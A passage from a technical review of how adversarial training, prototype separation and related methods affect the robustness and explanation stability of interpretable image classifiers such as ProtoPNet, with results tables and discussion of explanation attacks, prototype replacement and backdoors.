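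| Adversarial with smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |

Sparsity measures how far the map concentrates on a few pixels. The faithfulness score comes from another test that removes pixels. Output stability divides the change in the explanation by the change in the logits, so a higher score is worse, and adversarial training raised it on all three datasets. Part of this may be an artefact, because adversarial training reduces changes in the logits, which raises the score even if the explanation moves no more than before. Adversarial training made the maps more stable under random noise in the input, and smoothing improved this further.

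Smoothing barely affected output stability on CIFAR-10, but on Fashion-MNIST it lowered the score from 13.12 to 11.77, compared with 11.03 for ordinary training. Its effect on faithfulness varied. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the score for plain gradients rose from 0.13 to 0.19, while on Fashion-MNIST the score for integrated gradients fell from 0.31 to 0.28. The robust accuracies are hard to compare with other work because the training budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, or about 25/255 on a 0-to-1 scale, and 54.3% at that budget would be far better than published defenses suggest is possible.

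Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps for 20 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without saying which network had produced each map. On a five-point scale, the students' average trust in the classification was 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 for adversarial training with smoothing. Asked which of three maps was easiest to understand, 58% chose smoothing, 27% chose adversarial training alone and 15% chose ordinary training. The students couldn't check which pixels the networks used, so their ratings measure how convincing the maps are, and a convincing map can make people trust a wrong prediction.

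A map can be stable and still highlight the wrong part of the image. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, address this with a method called EGAT, which also trains the map to cover a chosen region. It uses Grad-CAM, a generalization of the CAM that takes its weights from gradients. The loss is

$$L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda_1 L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{egl}}+\lambda_3 L_{\text{reg}}$$

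$L_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary classification loss. PGD finds an image that raises this loss, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ penalizes the resulting changes in both the class probabilities and the Grad-CAM map. The guidance term $L_{\text{egl}}$ compares the clean image's map with a mask of regions that ought to matter, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ regularizes the network on mixtures of training images.

On eight datasets from two domain-shift benchmarks, EGAT reportedly improves adversarial accuracy by 37% over competing methods, with 16% more training time. Several of these methods don't use adversarial training, so this isn't necessarily a gain over PGD training. The attack in EGAT's loss targets only the class, not the explanation map. Supervising the map also makes it weaker evidence of what the network relies on, because a network could learn to produce maps that match the mask while its prediction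 still depends partly on the background.

### Networks with interpretable components

The experiments so far used post hoc explanations of ordinary networks. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) came closer to interpretability by design in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. They kept a trained network's features and replaced its last layer with a sparse linear one, so each class score depends on a few features that a person can inspect. The sparse networks remained accurate, and people could follow their decisions more easily.

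Wong and colleagues applied sparse layers to both ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Robust features have an advantage because a sparse layer is only as readable as the features it uses. When Boopathy and colleagues altered images to excite a single unit as strongly as possible, recognizable textures appeared for networks trained with PGD, Int or Int2, but not for the ordinary network. The sparse layers were meant to find faults such as spurious correlations, not to test whether an attacker can change which few features a prediction relies on.

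B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022, build the alignment between weights and input into every unit. An ordinary linear unit computes $\hat w^\top x$. A B-cos unit with a weight vector $\hat w$ of length 1 computes

$$\hat w^\top x\;|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}$$

With $B$ above 1, a B-cos unit responds weakly unless its input points in nearly the same direction as its weights, which pushes training towards weights that match common patterns in the data. The whole network computes $W(x)\,x$, where the matrix $W(x)$ depends on the input. The explanation is therefore faithful in the sense that the pixels' contributions add up exactly to the class score, but it can still be unstable because a small perturbation can change $W(x)$. No published experiment appears to have trained a B-cos network adversarially, so it is unknown whether the alignment from B-cos units and the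 alignment from adversarial training reinforce each other.

Part of Boopathy and colleagues' argument applies directly to ProtoPNets and CBMs. Their inequality holds whenever the parts of an explanation add up to the class score. In a ProtoPNet, these parts are the prototype similarities multiplied by their weights. In a CBM with a linear class predictor, they are the weighted concept scores, plus a constant that cancels out. An attack that changes the class must therefore change these parts by an amount that grows with the margin of the original prediction. Training that keeps all the parts nearly unchanged would also protect the class. The inequality does not rule out attacks that change the explanation but keep the class, such as the swap of woodpecker similarities described earlier.

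## ProtoPNet trained with single-step adversarial examples

ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if its similarity scores match what people see as similar. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this by using adversarial noise to make the network match image patches that look different to a person, and JPEG compression to make it score patches differently when they look the same. They then trained ProtoPNets on FGSM examples to see whether the noise attack would still work.

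### Moving a head prototype to the stomach

The attacker starts with a correctly classified photograph and one of its best-matching prototypes, such as a bird's head. Let $S$ be the cells of the feature grid where the prototype matches best, and $T$ the cells where the attacker wants it to match instead, such as those over the stomach. If $s_p(x,c)$ is the similarity between prototype $p$ and the feature vector in cell $c$, the attack solves

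$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{c\in T}s_p(x+\delta,c)\;-\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c\in S}s_p(x+\delta,c)$$

The perturbation raises the similarity at the stomach and lowers it at the head. Hoffmann and colleagues used PGD with a budget of 8/255 and 40 steps of 2/255, and perturbed only the patches that matter for these scores.

They attacked ProtoPNets with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 backbones, trained on CUB. In their examples, the head prototype matched the stomach with a similarity of about 4 or more, which is very high for these networks, and the noise was too faint for a person to see. The networks still classified all the perturbed images correctly.

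The class stayed the same even though the objective contains no term to keep it unchanged. This is probably because max-pooling passes on the strength of the best match but not its location, and the attack raises the similarity at its target.

Anyone can see that matching a stomach with a head is a mistake. Hoffmann and colleagues worry more about medical images, where users may be using the network's explanation to learn which patterns indicate a disease, and so may not notice an absurd match.

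### The defense and its results

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 ProtoPNets with a fast form of adversarial training from Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020). Each update starts from a random perturbation within the 8/255 budget, takes one FGSM step of 10/255, and clips the result to the budget. They trained for 10 epochs, using 40 augmented copies of each training image.

To measure the explanation's robustness, they randomly selected 200 correctly classified test images for each network and took the five prototypes with the highest similarity in each image. For each prototype, they ran the 40-step attack to move its match to an arbitrary different patch. They counted the attack on an image as successful if at least one of the five prototypes had a higher similarity at the new patch than at the old one. They measured robust accuracy on the whole test set with 10-step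 PGD at 8/255.

| Backbone and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Explanation attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18, FGSM | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34, ordinary | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34, FGSM | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

FGSM training cut the success of the explanation attack by about two thirds with ResNet-18 and slightly more with ResNet-34. It also lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points, more than the average drop of 14 points that Bunzel found for robust CIFAR-100 networks. The remaining robust accuracy is low, but it shows that training did not collapse completely, as single-step training sometimes does.

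The explanations seem to have been more robust than the class predictions. ResNet-18's robust accuracy is 28% of its clean accuracy, whereas all five prototypes resisted the attack in 66% of the correctly classified images. For ResNet-34, the figures are 41% and 73%. The comparison is rough because the class attack took fewer steps and the two attacks have different objectives. The result is still surprising because the training loss protected only the class prediction.

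Sampling error cannot explain the improvement, but it makes the seven-point difference between the two backbones unreliable. With 200 images, the standard error of the success rates after FGSM training is about three points.

Another problem is that each network was attacked on its own set of 200 correctly classified images. The FGSM-trained networks classify fewer birds correctly, so their images were probably easier, and explanations may also be harder to attack on easier images. But the ordinary ResNet-18 resisted the attack on only one of its 200 images, so testing it on easier images would hardly have changed its result. The selection matters more for the FGSM-trained networks, because they misclassify over 40% of the test photographs and the experiment did not measure how stable their explanations are on those photographs.

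The success criterion has several quirks:

- An image counts as a success if any of its five prototypes moves. The share of individual prototypes that moved in the FGSM-trained ResNet-18 could therefore be anywhere from about 7% to 34%.
- The new patch can be next to the old one and show the same part of the bird, so a success does not always mean an absurd explanation.
- The criterion does not check whether the class stayed the same, so some successes may have changed the class as well.

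A stronger attack might also succeed more often. An attacker could minimize the distance instead of maximizing the similarity, which would avoid the weak gradients of ProtoPNet's similarity formula. AutoAttack would probably give lower robust accuracies than the 15.8% and 24.2% from 10-step PGD.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested one training recipe with one budget and did not compare it with multi-step PGD training or TRADES. The 20-point loss of clean accuracy therefore applies only to this recipe, and another might balance clean accuracy and robustness better.

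### Why protecting the class also steadies the explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues did not assume the defense would work, because their attack had not caused any misclassifications. They report the improvement without explaining it, but ProtoPNet's structure may be the reason.

The class attack and the explanation attack both have to work through the same feature vectors. Suppose a head prototype $p$ is at distance $d_S$ from the vector $z_S$ of the head cell and at a larger distance $d_T$ from the vector $z_T$ of the stomach cell. Similarity falls with distance, so the attack succeeds only if the stomach vector ends up closer to the prototype than the head vector. By the triangle inequality, this requires

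$$\|\Delta z_T\|+\|\Delta z_S\|\;\ge\;d_T-d_S$$

where $\Delta z_T$ and $\Delta z_S$ are the changes that the perturbation causes in the two vectors. Training that makes the feature vectors move less therefore makes the explanation attack harder, provided that it does not shrink the gap $d_T-d_S$ by as much.

Training on the class loss encourages the backbone to limit this movement. An attacker trying to make the network mistake a clay-coloured sparrow for a Brewer's sparrow can move a patch towards a Brewer's sparrow prototype, which raises that species' score, or move patches away from the clay-coloured sparrow's prototypes. FGSM training includes such perturbations and penalizes the backbone's response to them. The resulting features should also respond less to an attack that tries to move a head prototype's match, because that attack has to pass through the same convolutional layers.

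The protection has gaps, however. Training on the class loss does not prevent a perturbation from moving the stomach vector towards a head prototype of the correct species, because the species' score then stays the same or rises. Max-pooling also discards changes in a patch that is not the best match for any prototype, so these changes do not affect the class loss until the patch becomes a prototype's best match. These gaps may be why the explanation attack still succeeds on about a third of the images.

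This account fits Boopathy and colleagues' finding that PGD-trained networks had much more stable activation maps even though the training loss had no term for them. It is still an inference, because Hoffmann and colleagues did not measure how far the feature vectors moved. One way to close the gaps would be to add the explanation attack's objective to the inner maximization, so that training also penalizes perturbations that move a match without harming the classification.

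### Compression artefacts and ordinary augmentation

Non-adversarial perturbations can also disturb ProtoPNet's explanations. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and compressed their training images to 20% JPEG quality, as might happen if a developer collected photographs from different sources. They compared each network's accuracy on the original test images with its accuracy on test images compressed the same way.

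With ResNet-34, accuracy was 82.1% on test images with matching compression and 46.1% on the originals. The other two backbones showed similar drops. The networks had evidently learned to use the compression artefacts to identify the species, but their explanations did not show this. A heat map might mark a head or a wing, and the user would assume that its shape or colour mattered. When Hoffmann and colleagues removed the compression, the similarity scores dropped sharply and different prototypes scored highest, although the photographs looked almost the same.

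The remedy was to compress each training image with a probability of 50%, regardless of its species. ResNet-34 then reached 76.6% on the partly compressed test set and 77.7% on the original one. The top prototypes' scores also became less erratic, though they still changed somewhat.

This augmentation reduced accuracy far less than FGSM training did. On the original test images, the ResNet-34 network was 1.9 points less accurate than the one trained without compression, the VGG-19 network was 0.1 points less accurate, and the ResNet-18 network was 0.6 points more accurate. But the augmentation requires the developer to know which disturbance to expect. Adversarial training in principle covers every perturbation within its budget, and its much larger loss of accuracy reflects this broader aim.

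### Scoring prototypes by the body part they match

Hoffmann and colleagues calculated the success rate without considering what the old and new patches show. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* by using CUB's part annotations, which mark the locations of 15 body parts such as the back, breast, eye and leg.

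They find which parts a prototype matches in an image by enlarging the prototype's similarity map to the size of the image and centring a 72×72-pixel box on the highest value. A 15-element binary vector $o_j(x)$ records which parts lie inside the box for prototype $j$ and image $x$.

The *consistency score* measures whether a prototype matches the same part in different birds. For each prototype, Huang and colleagues average $o_j(x)$ over the test images of the prototype's own species. A prototype counts as consistent if the same part lies inside the box in at least 80% of these images. The score is the percentage of consistent prototypes.

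The *stability score* measures whether a prototype still matches the same parts after a perturbation $\xi$. With $M$ prototypes, and $I_j$ the test images of prototype $j$'s species, it is

$$S_{\text{sta}}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{x\in I_j}\mathbb{1}\{o_j(x)=o_j(x+\xi)\}$$

The indicator equals 1 if the two vectors are identical and 0 otherwise. In the standard version, $\xi$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. In the adversarial version, PGD searches for a perturbation that disrupts the prototypes' similarity maps, and the parts are then compared in the same way. The adversarial version closely resembles the head-on-stomach attack, except that the attacker gains nothing by moving a match to a patch that contains the same annotated parts.

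Huang and colleagues scored five existing types of network and one of their own. These are the ranges across five convolutional backbones, with the stability scores for Gaussian noise:

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5 | 19.8–28.9 | 68.7–73.2% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6 | 53.8–60.4 | 78.0–80.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5 | 55.3–62.7 | 78.4–82.0% |
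| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9–61.4 | 53.5–64.7 | 77.9–83.3% |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1 | 58.2–67.5 | 81.4–84.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 56.5–72.0 | 63.5–72.1 | 82.5–86.5% |

ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, ProtoPool shares them between classes, Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype shift relative to one another, and TesNet constrains the geometry of its prototypes. Random noise alone changed the parts that ProtoPNet's prototypes matched in at least 40% of cases, and most of its prototypes failed the consistency test. Huang and colleagues report that the results with adversarial noise agreed with those for random noise.

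Huang and colleagues' own network improves on ProtoPNet without adversarial training. A cell in the final grid of a deep layer can carry information from distant parts of the image, so its position doesn't reliably show which part it describes. Shallow layers keep more spatial detail, so they add a loss that penalizes the network when the similarity between any two cells in the deep layer differs much from the similarity between the same two locations in a shallow layer. The network also computes each class score from that class's prototypes alone.

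With ResNet-34, a version with neither feature had a stability score of 66.3 and an accuracy of 82.3%. Restricting each class to its own prototypes raised these to 69.9 and 83.6%, and adding the loss raised them to 72.1 and 84.0%. Stability under random noise thus improved together with clean accuracy, whereas FGSM training had increased resistance to attack but lowered clean accuracy by 20 points. However, a network that tolerates random noise can still fail against a perturbation that an attacker has optimized.

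Across the benchmark, Huang and colleagues found that more accurate networks generally had higher consistency and stability scores. They concluded that interpretability and accuracy need not conflict in part-prototype networks. However, the benchmark compares architectures and does not include adversarial training. In Hoffmann and colleagues' work, adversarial training made the networks less accurate but their explanations more stable. A developer therefore can't rely on clean accuracy to predict whether an explanation will remain stable under attack.

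The stability score can also understate or overstate stability. If the box shifts by a few pixels and an annotated point near its edge drops out, the score counts a change even though the prototype still matches essentially the same region. If a prototype matches empty background before and after the perturbation, both vectors contain only zeros and the score counts the prototype as stable. The consistency score would reveal the second problem, so the two scores are more informative together.

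Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, offer a finer set of measures for ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, a network that learns its prototypes without storing explicit prototype vectors. They change an image's brightness, contrast and colour slightly, and add mild noise, blur and JPEG compression. For each of the five strongest prototypes, they measure how many cells the best match moves, how much its similarity changes, and how far the prototype moves up or down the ranking. They also measure changes in the logits and in the rank of the predicted class, so the stability of the explanation can be judged separately from that of the prediction. The perturbations are not adversarial, but the same measures would work with images from an attack.

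### Adversarial training of later prototype networks

Little work seems to have extended the FGSM experiment to ProtoPNet's many descendants. *This looks like what?* surveys 53 papers on part-prototype models from 2019 to 2025 and lists adversarial attacks under safety and practical use, a category that it found none of the papers address. However, the survey considered only leading venues and left out workshop papers, including the one by Hoffmann and colleagues, so it may have missed relevant work elsewhere.

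In one related line of work, training pushes the prototypes of different classes apart, with or without adversarial examples. In another, Sourati and colleagues tested prototype networks for text classification against several kinds of altered text in 2024 and found that adding adversarial examples to the training data made the networks more robust. Attacks on text replace or alter words, so this result is weak evidence about perturbations of pixels. None of this work shows whether a newer architecture with stable prototypes, such as the one from Huang and colleagues, would lose less accuracy than ProtoPNet under the same adversarial training.

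### Replaced prototypes

Adversarial training is designed for attackers who can change the image but not the network. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) consider an attacker who has access to the model and can change it. They attack ProtoViT, which compares image patches with prototypes, as ProtoPNet does, but uses a vision transformer as its backbone.

They took a ProtoViT that classified bird species and replaced its prototypes with patches from photographs of cars. For each stored prototype, they searched the car photographs for the patch with the most similar feature vector and stored that vector instead. Retraining the last layer then recovered some of the lost accuracy. With the smallest of three backbones, accuracy on CUB fell from 84.5% to 77.8%, but with the other two it fell only from 86.1% to 83.6% and from 87.2% to 85.7%. The network still recognized most of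 the birds, although its explanations compared an eye with a headlight or a wing with a car door.

Chen and colleagues' margin argument for ProtoPNet's projection step helps explain why this is possible. The argument requires only that the prototypes move a short distance in feature space, regardless of which image supplies the new vectors. If a patch of a car has nearly the same feature vector as a patch of a bird, swapping one vector for the other ruins the explanation but barely affects the classification.

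The attack may be hard to notice if the software shows users only small patches. People who expect to find a resemblance often do, and some of the matches looked plausible because the bird and the car were the same colour. Baniecki and Biecek take this as evidence that a convincing picture of a prototype does not make the network's reasoning interpretable. PIP-Net has no projection step, so this attack does not apply to it.

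García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, raise a similar concern about prototypes that a decoder turns back into images. They trained such networks on MNIST and designed one experiment to show that a network can classify accurately while displaying prototypes that look like a 0 but that it internally associates more closely with a 1. A user who checks only whether the images look right would miss the mismatch.

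Robust features would not prevent any of this. The test image contains no perturbation, and an attacker who can overwrite the prototypes does not need one. Checking that each stored prototype comes from the claimed training image would defend more directly against replaced prototypes.

### Backdoors

A backdoor makes a network behave normally unless an image contains a particular pattern, the trigger, which changes the prediction. The attacker plants the backdoor during training or fine-tuning. Baniecki and Biecek studied backdoors in PIP-Nets that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone x-rays as normal or abnormal. The triggers were small patches in a corner of the image.

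Baniecki and Biecek trained their backdoors to keep the prototype network from highlighting the trigger in its explanation, which would expose the attack. In the *disguising* version, adding the trigger to an image changes the predicted class but has little effect on the explanation. In the *red herring* version, the explanation changes too, and can present misleading evidence for the wrong class.

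Across three convolutional backbones and both datasets, triggers changed 75% to 91% of predictions in the disguising version and 78% to 97% in the red herring version. The newest backbone, ConvNeXt-T, was the easiest to attack. On skin lesions, its disguising backdoor worked on 91.0% of images and lowered ordinary accuracy only from 87.6% to 87.5%. The ResNets often lost several points of accuracy, which might alert a careful developer.

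Inspecting all the prototypes before deployment would not immediately reveal the backdoor, because users see a prototype through the example images that match it best, and those images may not contain the trigger. In some cases the explanation did highlight the trigger, but a user who saw an ordinary explanation could not conclude that the image had no trigger.

Training on small perturbations gives no clear protection against backdoor attacks. A visible trigger patch changes a few pixels by far more than the 8/255 budget. The attacker also mislabels the images that contain the trigger, so adversarial training on them would teach the network to give the wrong answer even when the trigger is slightly perturbed. An attacker who fine-tunes the network after adversarial training can also undo its robustness.

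Baniecki and Biecek suggest that concept bottleneck models (CBMs) may be safer because CBMs have no projected prototypes to replace, and because a user can check a named concept such as "bone spur" against the image more easily than an unlabelled heat map. They base this argument on the models' design. They did not attack a CBM and knew of no work on backdoors in CBMs.

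## Pushing class prototypes apart, with and without adversarial examples

To change a prototype network's prediction, an attacker has to move an image's feature vectors far enough to match another class's prototypes. A developer can make this harder by training the backbone to respond less to perturbations, as adversarial training does, or by placing the prototypes of different classes further apart.

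Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to gain robustness from prototypes in *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning*. They replaced a network's softmax layer with a few learned prototypes per class and assigned each image to the class of the nearest one. They also added a loss that pulls the image's feature vector towards the nearest prototype of its own class. They attributed adversarial examples to the softmax layer, but the robustness they claimed to demonstrate was in rejecting images of unknown classes and learning new classes later.

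### Where attacks on a bird classifier succeed

Nakka and Salzmann (2020), in *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features*, first examined how attacks succeed. They ran PGD on four photographs of black-footed albatrosses and checked which regions two networks relied on when misclassifying the attacked images. One network was ProtoPNet, and the other was an attentional pooling network, which weights image regions with learned attention maps and has no prototypes.

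The attentional network misclassified all four birds as Laysan albatrosses, a closely related species. It relied on the beak, which looks much the same in both species. ProtoPNet made this kind of mistake on one photograph. On another, it matched a wing to a beak prototype of the wrong species, and on the other two it matched background, such as water, to a background prototype that resembles those of many other classes.

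Nakka and Salzmann concluded that ProtoPNet has two weaknesses: the informative parts of similar species lie close together in feature space, and some prototypes encode background. Four photographs are too few to show how often either weakness matters, so support for the diagnosis depends on whether fixing these weaknesses makes the network more robust.

### Attention-weighted clustering and separation

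Their network adds an attention module to ProtoPNet. The module applies one shared filter and one filter per class to the backbone's features. It multiplies the resulting maps and averages each product over the image to get a score for each class. The attention $a^t$ at each cell $t$ of the feature grid is the largest value across the class maps at that cell. The prototype branch multiplies its similarity maps by this attention before max-pooling, so a background cell with little attention contributes little to the prediction.

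Two further losses shape the feature space. For an image of class $y$ with feature vectors $x^t$, and with $P_y$ the prototypes of that class, they are

$$L_{\text{clst}}=\sum_t a^t\min_{p\in P_y}\|x^t-p\|^2,\qquad L_{\text{sep}}=-\sum_t a^t\min_{p\notin P_y}\|x^t-p\|^2$$

Minimizing $L_{\text{clst}}$ pulls each high-attention cell towards the nearest prototype of its own class, and minimizing $L_{\text{sep}}$ pushes it away from the nearest prototype of any other class. The original ProtoPNet has similar terms, but its cluster term requires only one patch of the image to lie close to a prototype of the right class.

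These losses leave low-attention cells free to drift towards any prototype. Weighting such cells by inverted attention made training unstable, so Nakka and Salzmann also weight each image's cells by the attention maps of the other images in the batch. The distances don't depend on which map supplies the weight, so the sum simplifies to

$$L_{\text{reg}}=\sum_t A^t\Big(\lambda_1\min_{p\in P_y}\|x^t-p\|^2-\lambda_2\min_{p\notin P_y}\|x^t-p\|^2\Big)$$

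where $A^t$ is the total attention that the whole batch gives to position $t$. A patch of water in one photograph therefore counts if other photographs have a bird in the same position. In practice each class ends up with about one background prototype, and these background prototypes cluster together across classes. Their similarity scores stay near zero because the attention on the background is low.

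Despite the paper's title, Nakka and Salzmann weight clustering far more heavily than separation, setting $\lambda_1$ to 10 or 100 and $\lambda_2$ to 0.08. The full objective adds the cross-entropy losses of the attention module and the prototype branch. Training follows ProtoPNet's usual stages, including projecting prototypes onto patches of training images, and uses no adversarial images.

### Accuracy on birds and cars

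Nakka and Salzmann tested the network on cropped photographs from CUB and Stanford Cars, which contains 16,185 photographs of 196 car models. They also trained versions of both networks with the single-step FGSM method that Hoffmann and colleagues later used for ProtoPNet. The table shows the results on CUB. "Separated" means the prototype branch of their network, and the PGD attacks take 10 steps. The last column shows accuracy on images that PGD perturbed to fool a separate, ordinary VGG-16 classifier.

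| Backbone and network | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Transfer from VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ProtoPNet | 69.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 22.9% |
| VGG-16, separated | 73.2% | 38.4% | 30.1% | 15.4% |
| VGG-16, ProtoPNet with FGSM | 60.1% | 35.9% | 10.3% | 58.4% |
| VGG-16, separated with FGSM | 63.0% | 48.1% | 28.6% | 61.1% |
| VGG-19, ProtoPNet | 73.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| VGG-19, separated | 75.4% | 42.4% | 31.0% | 30.4% |
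| VGG-19, ProtoPNet with FGSM | 55.1% | 29.7% | 9.6% | 53.6% |
| VGG-19, separated with FGSM | 64.4% | 50.4% | 28.7% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-34, ProtoPNet | 75.1% | 4.1% | 1.0% | 39.1% |
| ResNet-34, separated | 76.3% | 14.2% | 13.0% | 46.0% |
| ResNet-34, ProtoPNet with FGSM | 57.9% | 40.3% | 18.4% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-34, separated with FGSM | 57.6% | 44.9% | 19.9% | 57.1% |

Under PGD, the separated networks did far better than plain ProtoPNets. With the two VGG backbones, they also did better than adversarially trained ProtoPNets, although they were trained without adversarial images. With ResNet-34, they did worse than the adversarially trained ProtoPNet at both perturbation budgets, by 26 points at 2/255.

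The results on cars were similar for networks trained without adversarial images. With VGG-16, PGD at 8/255 reduced ProtoPNet's accuracy to 0.0% and the separated network's to 32.9%. But adversarial training was a much stronger baseline here. An attentional pooling network with FGSM training and no separation losses reached 50.8%, with a clean accuracy of 86.2%. The claim that separation can match adversarial training therefore holds only for some backbones and baselines.

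Nakka and Salzmann also combined the two approaches on cars. With VGG-16 and FGSM training, the separated network scored 83.7% on clean images and 51.9% under PGD at 8/255, while a ProtoPNet scored 64.4% and 13.4%. Separation seems to help a great deal here, but the ProtoPNet may have trained badly. The VGG-19 ProtoPNet reached only 30.0% clean accuracy, and they note in the preprint that it failed to converge. The ResNet-34 ProtoPNet in the preprint trained well and reached 78.1% clean accuracy and 33.0% under the same attack.

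Results from other work suggest the same caution for birds. Hoffmann and colleagues' ResNet-34 ProtoPNet, trained with FGSM, was 1.2 points more accurate on clean images and 4.3 points more accurate under PGD than the network with separated prototypes and the same kind of training. With this backbone, any benefit from separation is smaller than the difference between the two groups' training runs.

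### Whether the defense is free

Nakka and Salzmann say that their method makes the network more robust without lowering its clean accuracy. On birds, the separated network was 1.2 to 4.2 points more accurate than their ProtoPNet baseline, but that baseline was weak. With VGG-16, it scored 69.0% and the separated network scored 73.2%, both below the 76.1% that Chen and colleagues had reported for ProtoPNet with the same backbone.

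In an ablation with VGG-16 that added the parts of the method one at a time, the gain in clean accuracy came from attention. Attention alone raised ProtoPNet's clean accuracy from 69.0% to 75.7%, and adding the two losses then lowered it to 73.2%.

On cars, the separated networks were 0.7 points less accurate than ProtoPNet with VGG-16 and 0.6 points less accurate with VGG-19. The attention module can also classify images without the prototype branch, but it was then almost three points less accurate than the attentional pooling network with either backbone. Adversarial training typically reduces accuracy by much more than these amounts.

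They also claim, plausibly but without giving training times, that the method adds almost no computation. The prototype layer already computes the distance from every cell to every prototype, so the new losses can reuse these distances. The attention module adds only one 1×1 filter per class plus a shared one. Each batch needs a single forward and backward pass through the backbone, about half the computation of FGSM training.

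### Whether the robustness is real

Nakka and Salzmann used FGSM and three iterative gradient attacks, PGD, BIM and BIM with momentum, with at most 10 steps. They didn't use AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published the same year, or report results for PGD with more steps or with restarts.

They also did not design an attack around the defense, beyond running PGD on the sum of the cross-entropy losses from the attention module and the prototype branch. Summing the losses may weaken the attack on the prototype branch, because an attacker who wants to fool only the prototypes has no reason to use part of the perturbation to change the attention module's class scores.

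Nakka and Salzmann argue that misleading gradients don't explain their results, because accuracy falls as the attack budget grows and transferred attacks are less successful than direct ones. Their table contradicts the second point. With VGG-16, the separated network correctly classified 30.1% of the birds under PGD, but only 15.4% when the images were made to fool another network. An attacker with full access to the separated network could use those transferred images too, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most 15.4%. (The text gives the transfer budget as 8/255, but a table heading gives 2/255, which would make the discrepancy worse.) On cars, accuracy was also lower under the transfer attack (23.4%) than under PGD (32.9%).

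The transfer attack reversed the ranking for VGG-16, with plain ProtoPNet keeping an accuracy of 22.9% on birds, more than the separated network. This may be partly because the separated network's features are closer to those of the ordinary VGG-16 used to make the attack images. With the other two backbones, the separated network did better than ProtoPNet.

The ResNet-34 results also need to be read with caution. When the PGD budget grew from 2/255 to 8/255, the separated network's accuracy fell only from 14.2% to 13.0%. With FGSM training added, it fell from 44.9% to 19.9%. A fourfold larger budget should help an attacker a lot, so PGD probably got stuck on the network trained without adversarial images.

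For VGG-16, FGSM training raised the separated network's accuracy under the transfer attack from 15.4% to 61.1%, but it did not improve accuracy under direct PGD at 8/255. The transfer result shows that separation is not a full substitute for adversarial training on birds, although the PGD result alone would suggest that it is.

### Why separation alone is not enough

The ablation also shows that pushing prototypes apart does not by itself produce robustness. These are the results with VGG-16 on CUB:

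| Prototype network | Clean | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 69.0% | 0.0% |
| With attention | 75.7% | 13.8% |
| With attention and separation | 69.8% | 0.0% |
| With attention and clustering | 73.7% | 18.7% |
| With attention and both losses | 73.2% | 30.1% |

The separation loss on its own removed even the small resistance that attention had provided. The pattern was the same when the attention module classified alone. It scored 14.1% with neither loss, 0.0% with only separation, 19.3% with only clustering and 21.8% with both.

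The likely reason is that a network can increase the distances between classes without making an attack harder. If training doubles every feature vector and prototype, the distance an attacker has to cover doubles, but so does the movement that a given perturbation causes. The separation loss falls, but the network is as easy to fool as before. Clustering counteracts this because inflated features would also lie further from the prototypes of their own class. A margin in feature space proves robustness only if there is also a limit on how much the backbone can stretch a perturbation.

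Nakka and Salzmann added two existing losses that separate the features of whole images, a triplet loss and a prototype conformity loss, to the attentional pooling network. With VGG-16 on birds, these networks kept 8.5% and 9.6% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, less than the unmodified network (11.7%) and the attention module trained with the new losses (21.8%). Similar bird species often differ only in a small patch of plumage, and a feature vector for the whole image can obscure that difference.

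### What happened to the prototypes' focus

Nakka and Salzmann compared the ten prototypes that each VGG-16 network had learned for the black-footed albatross. Several of ProtoPNet's prototypes showed background, and others covered a large part of the bird. The separated network had one background prototype, and the rest covered smaller regions. Most of the training and test images nearest to each informative prototype showed the same body part and came from the prototype's class.

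For one albatross photograph, ProtoPNet's strongest matches included a starling prototype even before any attack. Under attack, ProtoPNet matched the photograph to prototypes of several wrong species with high similarity. The separated network kept the same matches under attack, all from the correct species, but with lower similarity scores.

These examples suggest that the prototypes are more readable, but Nakka and Salzmann did not measure how focused they are. Huang and colleagues' consistency and stability scores later made this possible. Most of the examples under attack come from images on which the attack failed, so they show that the explanation can stay intact when the predicted class does not change, but not how often this happens.

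They also did not try an explanation attack, and the losses give little reason to expect protection against one. The losses push apart prototypes of different classes, but an attack that moves a head prototype's match to the stomach of the same bird involves only one class. The clustering loss pulls each cell towards its nearest prototype of the right class, and nothing keeps the head and stomach prototypes of that class apart. An attacker could also target the attention map. Because the map multiplies the similarities, a perturbation could move a match by lowering the attention on the head, without changing the head's similarity to the prototype.

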